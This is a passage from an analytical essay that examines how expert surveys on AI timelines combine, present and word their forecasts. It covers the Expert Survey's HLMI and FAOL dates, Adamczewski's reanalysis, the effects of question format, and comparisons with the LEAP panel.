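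The half-width of the band at a given year is about

1.96 · s / √N

where N is the number of respondents and s is the standard deviation of their probabilities for that year. The spread s doesn't shrink when more people answer, but the band does. Suppose s was 35 percentage points in both 2022 and 2023. With the 461 HLMI answers of 2022 the band extends about 3.2 points either side of the curve, and with the 1,714 of 2023 only about 1.7 points. The band has halved and nobody has changed their mind. Grace and colleagues warn about this in a caption, where they attribute the thinner 2023 band to the larger sample and not to converging predictions.

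The band can be narrow even when respondents disagree as much as possible. If half of the 774 people who answered about FAOL had said 0% for some year and the other half 100%, s would be 50 points, the largest possible value. The band would still extend only 3.5 points either side of the 50% average, and nobody's answer would fall inside it.

Adamczewski drew a band containing 95% of the individual curves and found that it covered almost the entire plot. He also found bands for the middle 80% and the middle 70% too wide to be very informative, so he used the middle half. When he pools the HLMI and FAOL answers, the middle half of respondents give probabilities from 1% to 60% for 2048, and from 25% to 100% for 2103.

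The original charts show some of the disagreement by including a random selection of individual curves as thin lines. AI Impacts pointed to those lines when it announced the 2023 results, writing that "individuals disagreed a lot". But a few dozen crossing lines are hard to read, and only the band looks like a measurement.

### Who disagrees with whom

Estimates differ most clearly by where respondents took their first degree. In the 2016 round, Grace and colleagues found that the 50% year for HLMI was 30 years away for respondents who had studied in Asia and 74 years away for those who had studied in North America. The gap was slightly larger between the two countries with the most respondents, China (28 years) and the United States (76 years).

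This gap varied widely by question. It was 0.4 years for truck drivers, about ten for surgeons and retail salespeople, 15 for AI researchers and 64 for FAOL. The Asian-educated respondents did not always give the earliest estimates. For the automation of AI research, respondents educated in Europe said 80 years, compared with 109 for those educated in Asia and 124 for those educated in North America.

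The 2019 survey in *Forecasting AI Progress* found a difference in the same direction, reporting that people educated in Asia gave timelines 49% shorter than people educated in North America. That figure seems to come from reading a coefficient on a logarithmic scale as a percentage, and converting it properly gives a little under 40%. The evidence is also weak, because the paper says that none of its significant predictors would survive a correction for the number of tests.

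In the Expert Survey, Grace and colleagues report that Asian-educated respondents expected HLMI significantly sooner than North American-educated ones in all three rounds from 2016 to 2023. In 2023, they expected it 11 years earlier than respondents from all other regions combined. This gap can't be compared directly with the earlier 44-year gap, because the comparison groups differ and the whole sample's HLMI date had moved closer.

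Where someone earned their first degree is only a proxy for where they come from. Many of the respondents educated in Asia work elsewhere, and *Forecasting AI Progress* cites an estimate that the proxy is wrong for up to 20% of people.

Seniority seems to matter much less. In 2016, neither citation counts nor years since starting a PhD predicted a person's HLMI date. In 2023, Grace and colleagues again found no significant effect of citations or time in the field, but they compared quarters of only 36 to 65 respondents each. With 50 people in each group and a spread of 35 points, two groups would have to differ by about 14 percentage points for the difference to be significant, so the researchers could easily have missed a moderate effect of seniority.

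Speciality doesn't explain much either. In a 2017 survey, Toby Walsh asked an almost identical question and got median dates of 2065 from robotics researchers and 2061 from AI experts. Grace and colleagues got 2057 from machine-learning researchers, and call the difference tiny compared with the one between respondents from Asia and North America.

The gap between researchers who studied in different regions is small compared with the differences between individuals. In 2023, the regions differed by 11 years, while the middle 70% of answers in the fixed-probabilities format spanned 43 years. Most of the disagreement must therefore be among people with similar backgrounds.

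Respondents may not realise how far apart they are. In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked 671 respondents how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about when HLMI would exist. Forty-four per cent said "not much", 46% "a moderate amount" and 10% "a lot". People can reasonably differ over what counts as "a lot", but about three in ten respondents in the fixed-probabilities format gave dates that were either at most 7 years away or at least 50.

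### Disagreement or noise

This analysis assumes that each answer reflects the respondent's opinion, but many answers may be closer to noise. The same person might have answered 15 years on one day and 40 on another. The range of answers would then exaggerate the range of views.

Some answers may reflect carelessness or misunderstanding. Only 7.6% of the 2023 respondents said they had given "a great deal" of thought to when something like HLMI would arrive, and Grace and colleagues estimated that the whole survey took a median of 16 minutes. Of the 2,752 people who answered timing questions, 206 gave probabilities that fell over time at least once. The team's filters caught those answers but couldn't detect careless ones that were logically possible. On a separate question about what drives AI progress, so many people answered exactly 0% or 100% that the team suspects a misunderstanding.

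Wording also affects the answers, as the gap between HLMI and FAOL suggests. Adamczewski grants that, because of such effects, purists might prefer to call expert opinion "undefined or unstable" rather than speak of disagreement. Wording differences can explain part of the width of any band that pools several versions of a question, but not the range from 7 to 50 years, because everyone in that group answered the same question in the same format.

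*Forecasting AI Progress* reports no significant correlation in the 2019 data between respondents' dates for human-level AI and their dates for single tasks. This seems to count against the idea that some researchers are consistently optimistic about AI and others consistently sceptical, since the optimists should have given early dates for both. However, each person forecast only three tasks, and the task questions asked when someone would achieve the task and make it public, which depends on what laboratories choose to work on. A respondent could also expect a machine-written bestseller soon and human-level AI late without contradiction.

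The direct test would be to ask the same people twice within a few weeks. The 2019 survey came closest, by returning to people who had answered in 2016. For the 49 people whose HLMI answers the team could match, the group's 50% year moved from 2062 to 2076, a change that was not statistically significant. This is weak evidence about individuals, because large changes in opposite directions can cancel out in a group figure. People who gave a different answer three years later may also have changed their minds.

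Some of the spread must be real, because random answers wouldn't depend on where people went to university, and the difference between Asia and North America appeared in every round. The two FAOL clusters are harder to interpret. They could reflect two views about AI, or two readings of the phrase "all occupations", with some people picturing nearly every job and others looking for one job that machines will never do.

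It is possible to calculate how much noise would matter. If a person's answer consists of a stable opinion plus an independent random error, then

variance of answers = variance of opinions + variance of errors

and the correlation between two askings a few weeks apart would equal the share of the total that comes from opinions. Suppose that share is only one half, which would make the survey a rather poor measuring instrument. The standard deviation of opinions is then √½, or about 71%, of the standard deviation of the answers. Applied on a logarithmic scale, which suits dates with a long late tail, this shrinks the range for an even chance of HLMI from 7 to 50 years to roughly 9 to 37. So even if half the variance in the answers were noise, the middle 70% of respondents would still hold opinions almost three decades apart.

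## Reanalysis: the same answers combined in other ways

When opinions differ that much, the method of combining them could matter a great deal. Adamczewski tested this on the 2023 data by keeping the answers fixed and changing the method. He had to write new code because the original analysis used notebooks whose cells someone had to run by hand in an undocumented order. His code is public, and AI Impacts' *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* presents it as a tool for anyone who wants to try a different analysis.

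### Fitting a curve to three points

A fitted gamma curve usually misses at least one of a respondent's three points. For example, the imaginary respondent answered 3, 8 and 30 years for 10%, 50% and 90%. A gamma curve with k = 2 that reaches 50% at 8 years gives 13% at 3 years, which is close, but 99% at 30 years. With k = 1, a curve that also reaches 50% at 8 years gives 93% at 30 years, which is closer, but 23% at 3 years.

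What counts as the best compromise depends on how the fitting procedure penalises a miss. Grace and her collaborators chose the curve with the smallest total squared error,

Σ (pᵢ − p̂ᵢ)²

where pᵢ is the probability the respondent gave for a year and p̂ᵢ is the curve's probability for the same year. On this measure, turning a 50% into a 60% is exactly as bad as turning a 90% into a 100%.

Those two errors represent very different changes of belief. In one of Adamczewski's examples, a respondent gave an event a 90% chance of happening within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave it 99.98%. This reduced the chance that it would take longer from one in ten to one in several thousand. Adamczewski calculates that the odds changed by a factor of 777.

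He prefers a measure called log loss:

−Σ [pᵢ · log p̂ᵢ + (1 − pᵢ) · log(1 − p̂ᵢ)]

Even a perfect fit has some log loss, so what matters is the excess over that minimum. Turning 90% into 99.98% adds about 26 times as much as turning 50% into 60%, while the squared errors are practically equal. Curves fitted by log loss no longer sacrifice the 10% or 90% answer to match the other two. They still can't pass through all three points, so Adamczewski also used "flexible" curves of his own, built by interpolation, which can. (The method behind them is proprietary, but he has published the fitted curves.)

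He informally estimates that squared error produces extremely poor fits for more than 15% of the answers. Yet the combined curve hardly changed when he switched to log loss, to flexible curves, or to other standard families such as the Weibull. He points out that most of the original fits were acceptable, but admits that he doesn't fully understand why the effect is so small.

Part of the explanation is probably arithmetic. Raising a probability from 90% to 99.98% changes the odds greatly but adds only about ten percentage points to the figure being averaged. If 15% of the HLMI curves were ten points too high in the same year, the averaged curve would be 1.5 points too high, which near its midpoint would shift the 50% year by roughly one year. Real errors partly cancel because some curves are too low. The median curve is resistant for a different reason, which is that raising a probability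 already above the median doesn't change the median.

So the 50% years for HLMI and FAOL would be about the same without the gamma curve. Respondents' curves can still be badly misleading when used one at a time, for instance to count how many respondents are nearly certain by some date. The comparison also gives no evidence about how to treat people who think the event may never happen, because gamma and Weibull curves both eventually rise to 100%.

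### Averaging or taking the median

The combining rule makes more difference. Adamczewski compared the averaged curve with the median curve for HLMI, FAOL and the four occupations. In all six cases, the median curve starts below the averaged curve, later overtakes it, and has more of its probability in a shorter period.

Skewed answers explain this. Suppose five respondents give probabilities of 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 60% for an early year. The 60% answer raises the average to about 16%, while the median is 5%. For a much later year, they might give 30%, 90%, 95%, 98% and 100%. The 30% answer lowers the average to about 83%, while the median is 95%. For FAOL, the median curve has overtaken the averaged curve by 2200.

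The two rules give the same result where their curves cross, so if the curves cross near 50%, the choice of rule hardly affects the 50% year. That seems to be roughly what happens with HLMI and FAOL. Adamczewski reports that his preferred method, applied to each question separately, gives 50% years very similar to the published 2047 and 2116. His charts of the two rules don't cover the 39 tasks, so the same might not hold for them.

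He also looked for a way to use the geometric mean of odds, which fails when respondents answer 0% or 100% because their odds are then zero or infinite. Computer arithmetic adds a bias because a computer can store a probability of 10⁻¹⁸ but rounds 1 − 10⁻¹⁸ to exactly 1, so a very high probability becomes certainty while an equally extreme low one doesn't.

The obvious repair is to cap the answers, for example by replacing everything above 90% with 90% and everything below 10% with 10%. (Statisticians call this winsorizing.) By 2060, the imaginary respondents Ana, Ben and Carl give 100%, 95% and 50%, and their ordinary average is about 82%. Their geometric mean of odds depends on where the cap is set:

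| Lowest and highest values allowed | Combined probability by 2060 |
|---|---|
| 10% and 90% | 81% |
| 1% and 99% | 93% |
| 0.1% and 99.9% | 96% |
| No cap | 100% |

The 81% is close to the ordinary average, and the survey data on HLMI and FAOL show a similar match. Adamczewski found that the averaged curve in those data roughly matches the geometric mean of odds with a cap at about 10% and 90%. He considers this capping extreme, and thinks it odd to ask people for their 10% and 90% years and then treat those probabilities as too extreme to trust.

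But in the fixed-probabilities format, nobody states a probability above 90% or below 10%. Any more extreme value comes from the fitted curve, and the 99.98% case is a good reason to distrust such values. The objection is stronger for the fixed-years format, where people type in their own 0% and 100%.

### Treating HLMI and FAOL as one question

Adamczewski's most visible change is to combine the HLMI and FAOL answers into a single forecast. His summary table gives these years:

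| Answers used | Combined curve | 20% year | 50% year | 80% year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI | Averaged, gamma fits | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL | Averaged, gamma fits | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| HLMI and FAOL pooled | Median, flexible fits | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

The 50% year for FAOL should be the published 2116, since that row lists the original method. Adamczewski doesn't explain the six-year difference, and he quotes 2116 elsewhere in the same report. His figure for HLMI matches the published one. Small differences in data handling could explain the FAOL discrepancy, because the FAOL curve is flat here. It takes 59 years to climb from 20% to 50%, so six years near the midpoint correspond to at most about three percentage points.

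The 50% year moves from 2047 in the top row to 2073 in the bottom row because of the added FAOL answers, not the median rule. The rule hardly moves either question's 50% year when the questions are kept apart.

A rough calculation separates the two effects. If Adamczewski had pooled the questions with equal weight but kept the averaged curve, the pooled probability for each year would be halfway between the HLMI and FAOL probabilities. Grace and colleagues put FAOL at 10% by 2037, and linear interpolation between the tabulated points puts HLMI at about 31% that year, so the pooled curve would reach 20% in about 2037. The same method gives a 50% year of about 2080, though the actual year would be somewhat earlier because the curves rise faster at first. In 2110 the pooled curve would be at only 65%, halfway between 80% for HLMI and 50% for FAOL, so it would reach 80% after that year.

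Pooling alone therefore moves the 50% year for HLMI by about three decades, to a year close to the 2073 in the table. The median rule mostly narrows the forecast, moving the 20% year from about 2037 to 2048 and the 80% year from after 2110 to 2103.

Adamczewski pools the forecasts because the definitions are so similar that the forecasts should in principle agree, and because he expects one headline number to spread whatever the survey team does. He looked at 20 articles that cited the 2023 results, and seven gave a date for HLMI or FAOL. In this small sample, six articles gave only the HLMI date, which was 69 years earlier than the FAOL date, and none gave only the FAOL date.

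More people answered about HLMI than about FAOL, so Adamczewski resampled the FAOL answers to give each question half the weight in the pooled forecast. If every answer had counted equally, HLMI would have had 69% of the weight, and the 50% year would have been about 12 years earlier by the rough calculation above.

Grilo (2025) reposted extracts from the reanalysis on the Effective Altruism Forum in *Experts' AI timelines are longer than you have been told?* One commenter, Dillon Grannis, pointed to the finding that at least a quarter of respondents gave automation by 2103 a probability of 100%, and wrote that these respondents didn't seem to be real experts. Grilo agreed and called them overconfident. Readers who discussed the result didn't object to pooling itself.

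This criticism depends on reading the fitted curves too literally. The survey had no question about 2103. A respondent who gave HLMI a 50% chance within 7 years and a 90% chance within 15 has a fitted curve that is practically at 100% by 2103, though they never claimed to be certain. The criticism is fair for some respondents, who entered 100% for an earlier year.

A better objection to pooling is that respondents may not have understood HLMI and FAOL as the same event. Grace and colleagues aren't sure they did, and the two questions came with different instructions. If respondents had different events in mind, the pooled curve is a forecast of neither. Adamczewski replies that Grace and colleagues already pool the fixed-years and fixed-probabilities formats, whose answers also differ systematically, so anyone who opposes pooling should, to be consistent, separate those too. But the parallel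 is imperfect, because those two formats use the same definition and the same assumptions. Reporting both 2047 and 2116 at least shows readers that the answer depends heavily on the question, which they can't see from the pooled year, 2073, alone.

### What Adamczewski would publish

Adamczewski rates how much each of his changes matters and how confident he is that it's an improvement:

| Change | Impact | Confidence |
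|---|---|---|
| Show the range of responses | High | Very high |
| Pool HLMI and FAOL | High | Moderate |
| Use the median curve | High | Very low |
| Use flexible curves | Minimal | High |

His new dates come almost entirely from pooling and the median curve, the changes he is least confident about. He is most confident about adding a shaded band for the middle half of respondents, which wouldn't change any date.

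Results from another panel support the band. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI experts and skilled forecasters in its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) attribute roughly half of the total variation in the experts' forecasts to disagreement between experts and the rest to each expert's own uncertainty.

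For text without a chart, Adamczewski suggests saying that experts think full automation is unlikely (20%) to be feasible by 2048 but probably will be (80%) by 2103. His even shorter version is that it is "most likely to become feasible between 2048 and 2103". This leaves out the probabilities, and a reader could easily take "most likely" to mean 90%, when his curve gives that period only 60%.

Quoting two points doesn't depend on his other choices. For HLMI alone, the original averaged curve reaches 20% in 2031 and 80% in 2110. Readers learn far more from those two dates than from "2047", and quoting them doesn't require settling the argument over pooling.

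### What other surveys call a median

Other survey teams also publish a "median" year, but they calculate different things. For *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom took the median of the years that respondents named for each probability, without fitting curves.

The published medians leave out anyone who ticked "never". This matters little for the 50% question, where only seven people did so, but 28 people (16.5%) did for the 90% question. If all 170 respondents answered and "never" counts as later than every year, the middle respondent is about 60% of the way through the 142 dated answers, instead of halfway. The published median of 2075 for a 90% chance is therefore too early for the whole group, unless so many people chose 2075 that including the "never" answers leaves the median unchanged.

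The mix of respondents mattered too. Müller and Bostrom surveyed four groups, three of which had medians between 2048 and 2050. The fourth group, people who had attended conferences on artificial general intelligence (AGI), had a median of 2040 and supplied 72 of the 170 responses. The overall median was also 2040.

*Forecasting AI Progress* fitted gamma curves but combined them by taking the median of everyone's k and, separately, the median of everyone's θ. The resulting gamma curve may not match any respondent's. Suppose three people have curves with k = 1 and θ = 20, k = 2 and θ = 4, and k = 5 and θ = 10. Their 50% years are about 14, 7 and 47 years away, so the median is 14 years. The median k is 2 and the median θ is 10, and the curve with those values reaches 50% after about 17 years.

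The researchers chose this method because they had seen evidence that it forecasts more accurately and is less sensitive to outliers. They had originally planned to average probabilities, which gave a less steep curve on the same data. They also applied the new method to the 2016 answers on HLMI and got 2058, while Grace and colleagues give 2061 for that round.

A median year can also be conditional on the event happening at all. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives a median year of 2050 for AGI, from experts on the LEAP panel who answered in April and May 2026. It defines AGI as a commercially available system that beats a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Panellists first estimated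 the chance that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that such a system exists, and the median expert gave 80%. They then said when they expected this if it does happen, and the 2050 median comes from that second question.

So 2050 isn't the year by which the experts give AGI a 50% chance. Multiplying the two medians gives

0.80 × 0.50 = 0.40

or roughly 40% by 2050. The conditional forecast reaches 25% in 2039 and 75% in 2065, which become about 20% and 60% in the same way. A straight line between 40% in 2050 and 60% in 2065 reaches 50% in 2057 or 2058.

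The 40% is approximate because the person in the middle on one question may not be in the middle on the other. Here are three invented panellists:

| | Chance before 2100 | Chance by 2050, if before 2100 | Chance by 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dana | 95% | 30% | about 29% |
| Eli | 80% | 80% | 64% |
| Fay | 40% | 50% | 20% |
| Median | 80% | 50% | about 29% |

The medians of the first two columns are the same as in the real panel, but the median chance by 2050 is 29%. If Dana and Fay swapped their answers in the middle column, those medians would stay the same, but the median chance by 2050 would rise to about 48%. The product of the medians is exact if the panellists rank in the same order on both questions, because the same person is then in the middle each time. Anyone with the individual answers can avoid the problem by multiplying each panellist's two numbers before taking the median.

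To answer the question, panellists also have to predict what the panel will think, which isn't quite the same as predicting AGI. Someone might be 90% sure that AGI will exist by 2100 but less sure that most of the panel will agree that it does. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* thanked the institute for revising an earlier report after criticism of a question with a similar framing.

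LEAP's 2050 is conditional on arrival before 2100, but the Expert Survey's 2047 for HLMI is not, so the two years are not directly comparable. The closest LEAP counterpart to 2047 is the 2057 or 2058 calculated above. Alternatively, the same condition can be added to the HLMI forecast. Its averaged curve is at roughly 75% to 80% in 2100 and reaches half of that in about 2041, which can be compared with LEAP's 2050. Either way the gap is about ten years, though the two surveys define their events differently and took place two and a half years apart.

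## Randomised question wording: how the form of the question moves the year

Researchers answer differently when the question has a different form. The Expert Survey shows by how much, because it assigns its question versions at random. With hundreds of people in each group, the groups should hold nearly the same views on average, so a large gap between their answers must come from the question. The gap between respondents who studied in Asia and those who studied in North America is harder to interpret, because the two groups may differ in many other ways.

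AI Impacts says it kept all the versions of the questions in later rounds because answers in the early rounds were sensitive to seemingly unimportant choices of wording. The differences below come from questions that the team had already checked for misunderstandings by asking test respondents to say aloud what they thought the questions meant.

### Years or probabilities

In 2023, the 50% year for HLMI was 2040 among people who answered in the fixed-probabilities format and 2057 among those who answered in the fixed-years format. This 17-year gap is larger than the 13-year shift between the 2022 and 2023 rounds. Grace and colleagues found that the fixed-years format also gave systematically later forecasts in 2016 and 2022.

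Chance can't explain this gap. The fixed-years group gave an average probability of 35% to HLMI arriving within twenty years of the survey, while the other group's averaged curve passed 50% before then. With about 850 people in each group, the standard error of the difference is at most 2.4 percentage points, however much respondents disagreed. The observed difference is more than six times that.

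The effect appears in the raw answers, so curve-fitting isn't responsible either. In the fixed-probabilities format, the median respondent put a 10% chance of HLMI 5 years away and a 50% chance 20 years away. In the fixed-years format, the median answers were 10% for 10 years and 50% for 40 years, so both waiting times were twice as long.

Adamczewski shows the same effect for a single occupation, retail salesperson. In the fixed-probabilities format, about 85% of people said machines would have a 50% chance of being able to take over the job by 2043 or earlier. In the fixed-years format, only about half gave a probability of 50% or more for 2043. The format therefore changed whether the 50% point fell before or after 2043 for roughly one respondent in three.

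Each respondent saw only one format, so the experiment measures a difference between groups. It can't show whether a particular respondent would have answered the two formats inconsistently.

### What the published year blends

The 2047 published for HLMI combines the two groups. If F_Y is the averaged curve of the fixed-years group, F_P that of the fixed-probabilities group and w the share of weight that goes to the first, the published year is the t at which

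w · F_Y(t) + (1 − w) · F_P(t) = ½

The combined curve for HLMI gives the two groups equal weight and reaches 50% in 2047, so one group's curve must be as far above 50% that year as the other's is below it. A straight line between the fixed-years group's average answers for 2043 and 2063 puts that group at about 39% in 2047, so the other group must be at about 61%.

A different mix would therefore have produced a different headline. Straight-line estimates give roughly these years:

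| Share of weight on the fixed-years format | 50% year for HLMI |
|---|---|
| None | 2040 |
| One quarter | about 2043 |
| One half (as published) | 2047 |
| Three quarters | about 2052 |
| All | 2057 |

The half-and-half split is reasonable when nobody knows which question format is more accurate, but the survey team chose it, not the respondents. More respondents wouldn't make the 2047 estimate less dependent on that choice. With 1,714 answers, sampling error moves the estimate by only a year or two, while one format alone gives a year 7 years earlier and the other gives one 10 years later.

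The question format can move the middle of a group's estimates by many years, but it has much less effect on their spread. The difference between the formats contributes about 0.11², or 0.013, of the total variance of 0.25 at the published year, which is 5%. The other 95% comes from respondents' own uncertainty and from disagreement among people who answered in the same format.

Grace and colleagues use HLMI as their example of the format effect, and other tasks may not show the same factor of two. For a task that did, a published 50% year ten years away would correspond to about 7 years in one format and 14 in the other. A published year of 2033 would then be a compromise between 2030 and 2037.

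### Why the formats might differ

One possible explanation is anchoring, the tendency of people's answers to shift towards a number in the question. People in the fixed-years format saw horizons of at most 50 years, which may suggest that a sensible answer falls within that range. This would make a near event look further away, as happened with retail salespeople, and should make a very distant event look closer.

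The FAOL answers allow a rough test of anchoring. In the fixed-probabilities format, the median respondent put a 10% chance of FAOL 40 years away and a 50% chance 70 years away. Because 70 years is beyond any horizon in the fixed-years format, anchoring on those horizons should have pulled the fixed-years answers earlier. But the median answer in that format was only a 10% chance within 50 years, which is later than the 40 years given for the same probability in the fixed-probabilities format. This simple kind of anchoring can't be the whole explanation.

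For HLMI, people in the fixed-years format gave lower probabilities for early years as well as late ones. A tendency to avoid extreme probabilities would not by itself explain this, because it would raise the probabilities for early years and lower only those for late ones.

A third possibility is that the fixed-probabilities format makes the event seem more certain. Someone asked for the year with a 90% chance may start by assuming that such a year exists, although "never" is an allowed answer. Someone in the fixed-years format can type 0% or 2%. If this is right, fixed-years answers should be later for every event, and they are. It seems the effect should also be largest for FAOL, the event people doubt most. The data fit this less well, because the median waiting time for a 10% chance doubled for HLMI but grew only from 40 to 50 years for FAOL.

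These checks compare medians from different groups, so they can't establish whether the horizons anchored people's answers. A direct test would randomly assign people different horizons, for instance 5, 10 and 20 years for some and 20, 50 and 100 for others.

### Tasks or occupations

The gap between HLMI and FAOL is much larger than the gap between the question formats, and it has appeared in every round. The last row of this table comes from Portfolio's account of the 2024 round, which AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* covers.

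| Round | HLMI | FAOL | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

By the survey's definitions, the gap shouldn't exist, and if there were one it should run the other way. HLMI covers every task. An occupation is a bundle of tasks, and coordinating them is one more task. So once HLMI is feasible, every occupation can be automated, and FAOL is feasible too. The reverse doesn't hold, because people do many things that belong to no job. For any year t,

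P(FAOL by t) ≥ P(HLMI by t)

and the 50% year for FAOL should be the same as the one for HLMI or earlier. The real answers break this rule in both formats. Among people in the fixed-years format in 2023, the average probability for 2043 was 35% for HLMI and 12% for FAOL. In the other format, the median time to an even chance was 20 years for HLMI and 70 for FAOL.

Random assignment again shows that the question causes the gap. But the two sets of questions differ in several ways, so the experiment can't show which difference matters.

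One difference is that only the HLMI question tells people to assume undisrupted science. The FAOL group was free to allow for wars or other disasters that might stop AI research, which would make its probabilities lower. It is possible to calculate how much of this the respondents would have to expect. If HLMI implies FAOL, then

P(FAOL by t) ≥ P(no disruption by t) · P(HLMI by t, given no disruption)

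For 2043, this means the chance of no disruption is at most 12.3 / 34.7, or about 35%. The same calculation for 2033 gives 33%. Respondents would have to expect about a two-in-three chance of a disruption bad enough to prevent HLMI within ten years, and almost no extra risk in the following ten years. The instruction may explain some of the gap, but hardly most of it.

The order of the questions is a more promising explanation, because respondents reach FAOL only after questions on single occupations, including one they expect to be among the last to become automatable. Someone who has just decided that the work of judges or nursery teachers won't be automatable until 2150 can't easily give an earlier date for all occupations. The HLMI group considered "every task" without first searching for the hardest one. The survey team could test this explanation by giving a random half of the FAOL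 group the main question first.

People may also read more into "occupation" than into "task". A job involves responsibility, trust and often a licence, so it is easy to confuse whether a machine could do the work with whether anyone would let it. Both questions include the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption", but *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, still describes the FAOL estimate as requiring "economic deployment" as well as capability. If specialists can make this mistake when writing a report, some respondents probably made it in a survey that took about 15 minutes.

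Grace and colleagues say they don't know what accounts for the gap. According to Portfolio, they still had no clear explanation after the 2024 round, though they thought the different definitions and wording might contribute.

The survey also provides a third way to estimate the date. Respondents estimated how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area of AI had covered since they began working in it. If someone has worked for ten years and thinks the area covered a third of the distance in that time, with two thirds remaining, the same pace gives another 20 years. The median projection in 2023 was 19 years, close to the 24 for HLMI and far from the 93 for FAOL. This is only weak evidence for the earlier date. Each projection assumes no acceleration and covers one area, whereas HLMI requires even the slowest area to reach human level.

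### One opinion, two events or no fixed opinion

Perhaps respondents have one opinion about when machines will overtake people, and both questions measure it badly. The true group opinion might then lie between 2047 and 2116, which is the best argument for pooling the answers to both questions. The 50% year for a single task would then contain an error of unknown size from the question wording, in addition to sampling error.

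Respondents may instead see HLMI and FAOL as two separate events, whatever the definitions imply. In that case, both dates could accurately reflect what they think, and estimates for tasks should be read as applying only to the task as worded. In 2023, the 50% year for wiring a new home was 17 years away. On this reading, that estimate doesn't tell us when electricians would be automated, because they also find faults in old houses and deal with customers.

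This can't be the full explanation, because people given the two question formats read the same definition of HLMI and their dates were still 17 years apart.

The remaining possibility is that many respondents had no date in mind until they were asked, and the question helped create their answer. The 50% years could still be useful for ranking tasks that people had considered in the same question format, but the calendar years themselves would mean little. Grace and colleagues also warn in the caption of their main chart that the questions about tasks, occupations and general human-level performance had different formats, which may have influenced the answers.

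Some changes of wording make little or no difference to the answers, which suggests that respondents' opinions have at least some stability. In 2023, half of the respondents to a question about AI safety research saw an extra example, about bias in AI systems, and it made no difference to how much priority they wanted that research to have. Three differently worded questions about the risk of human extinction or similar disempowerment had medians of 5% or 10%. However, answers to these questions can appear stable more easily than answers about dates, because the first question used a five-step scale and the medians of the others fell on round numbers.

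The most likely explanation for the answers on HLMI and FAOL is that researchers have real but vague views, definite enough to differ by region in every round but too vague to fix a date within a decade or two. Their views on a near and concrete task, such as playing Angry Birds, may well be firmer, as the narrow range of answers to that question suggests. But only a comparison of the two formats for that task would show how much its year depends on the form of the question.

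### Which date gets quoted

Someone citing the 2023 survey can choose between 2047, its date for HLMI, and 2116, its date for full automation of labour. Adamczewski checked the 20 articles on the first two pages of Google Scholar results for works citing the preprint. Six gave only the HLMI date and one gave both. Of the other 13, eleven gave no numbers from the survey, one gave only extinction risk, and one gave only dates for two tasks.

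Seven articles is a very small sample. Even if it were random, the 95% confidence interval for the share giving HLMI alone would run from 42% to almost 100%. It isn't random, because the articles were taken in Google Scholar's order and all appeared within a year of the preprint. The check also can't show why an author prefers HLMI. It might be because HLMI suits an argument about urgency, or because more than twice as many people answered that question.

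The survey team has done the same, but openly. The first finding listed in AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022) is 37 years until an even chance of HLMI, with a note in brackets that this figure "biasedly" leaves out the answers on FAOL.

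## Repeated surveys: how to read a shift across many tasks

Subtracting one round's 50% year from another's cancels out much of the effect of wording. The Expert Survey keeps its questions and mix of formats nearly constant, so a question that gets late answers in one round should get them in the next. The fall in the HLMI date between 2022 and 2023 is also too large to come from the format alone. Grace and colleagues point out that even respondents using the fixed-years format in 2023 put HLMI 34 years away, compared with 37 years in the combined 2022 forecast.

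Shifts are also hard to interpret because time passes between rounds, different people answer, and a task expected in three years can move earlier by much less than one expected in forty.

### What moved, and in which direction

Between 2022 and 2023, the 50% year moved earlier for 21 of the 32 repeated tasks and later for 11. Grace and colleagues report a mean shift of 1.0 year earlier, with a standard deviation of 2.0 years and a standard error of 0.18. The dates for HLMI, FAOL and all four occupations also moved earlier, HLMI by 13 years and FAOL by 48.

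The counts and the standard deviation limit how large the typical shift could have been. If the 11 tasks that moved later barely moved, the other 21 must have moved earlier by about 1.5 years on average to produce the overall mean of 1.0. If the 11 moved later by a year on average, the 21 must have moved earlier by about two years. The standard deviation rules out an average much above 2.4 years for the 21. The median shift was also toward earlier dates, since 21 of the 32 tasks moved that way, but these figures allow it to be anything from a few weeks to more than two years.

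Most tasks moved the other way over a longer period. Of 18 tasks that Grace and colleagues compare with the 2016 round, 15 had later 50% years and only three had earlier ones. Surgeons, retail salespeople and truck drivers also had later dates than in 2016, while AI researchers had an earlier one. (The journal version compares 18 tasks with 2016, although in the preprint Grace and colleagues describe all 32 questions as repeats from that round, apart from minor edits.)

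The claim that researchers "now expect AI to do these tasks sooner" is right for most of them compared with 2022, but wrong compared with 2016.

### Whether the average could be chance

A standard error estimates how far an average would typically stray if one could repeat the whole exercise. For 32 independent shifts with a standard deviation of 2.0 years, it is

2.0 / √32 ≈ 0.35

The published 0.18 is only half of that, and Grace and colleagues give no method where they report it. Dividing 0.35 by 1.96, the factor that turns a standard error into the half-width of a 95% confidence interval, gives 0.18. Someone may have applied that factor in the wrong place, but the match could also be a coincidence.

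Another possibility is that the 0.18 measures something else. The 0.35 treats the 32 tasks as a sample from all the tasks that the team might have chosen. One can instead keep these 32 tasks and estimate how much the average would change with different respondents. Suppose respondents' probabilities for a task have a spread of 35 percentage points. Each task had about 250 answers in 2023. In 2022 it had at most about 92, if all 738 respondents answered four tasks each. The difference between the two averaged curves then has a standard error of

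√(35²/250 + 35²/92) ≈ 4.3 percentage points

On a curve that climbs 4 points a year, this equals about 1.1 years for each task. For the average of 32 tasks, it is 1.1 / √32, or about 0.19 years. The inputs are guesses, but a figure near 0.18 could be a reasonable answer to the narrower question.

With a standard error of 0.35, the 95% confidence interval for the mean shift runs from 0.3 to 1.7 years earlier. If the true mean shift were zero, about 0.8% of samples would have a mean shift at least this far from zero. With a standard error of 0.18, the interval would run from 0.6 to 1.4 years earlier.

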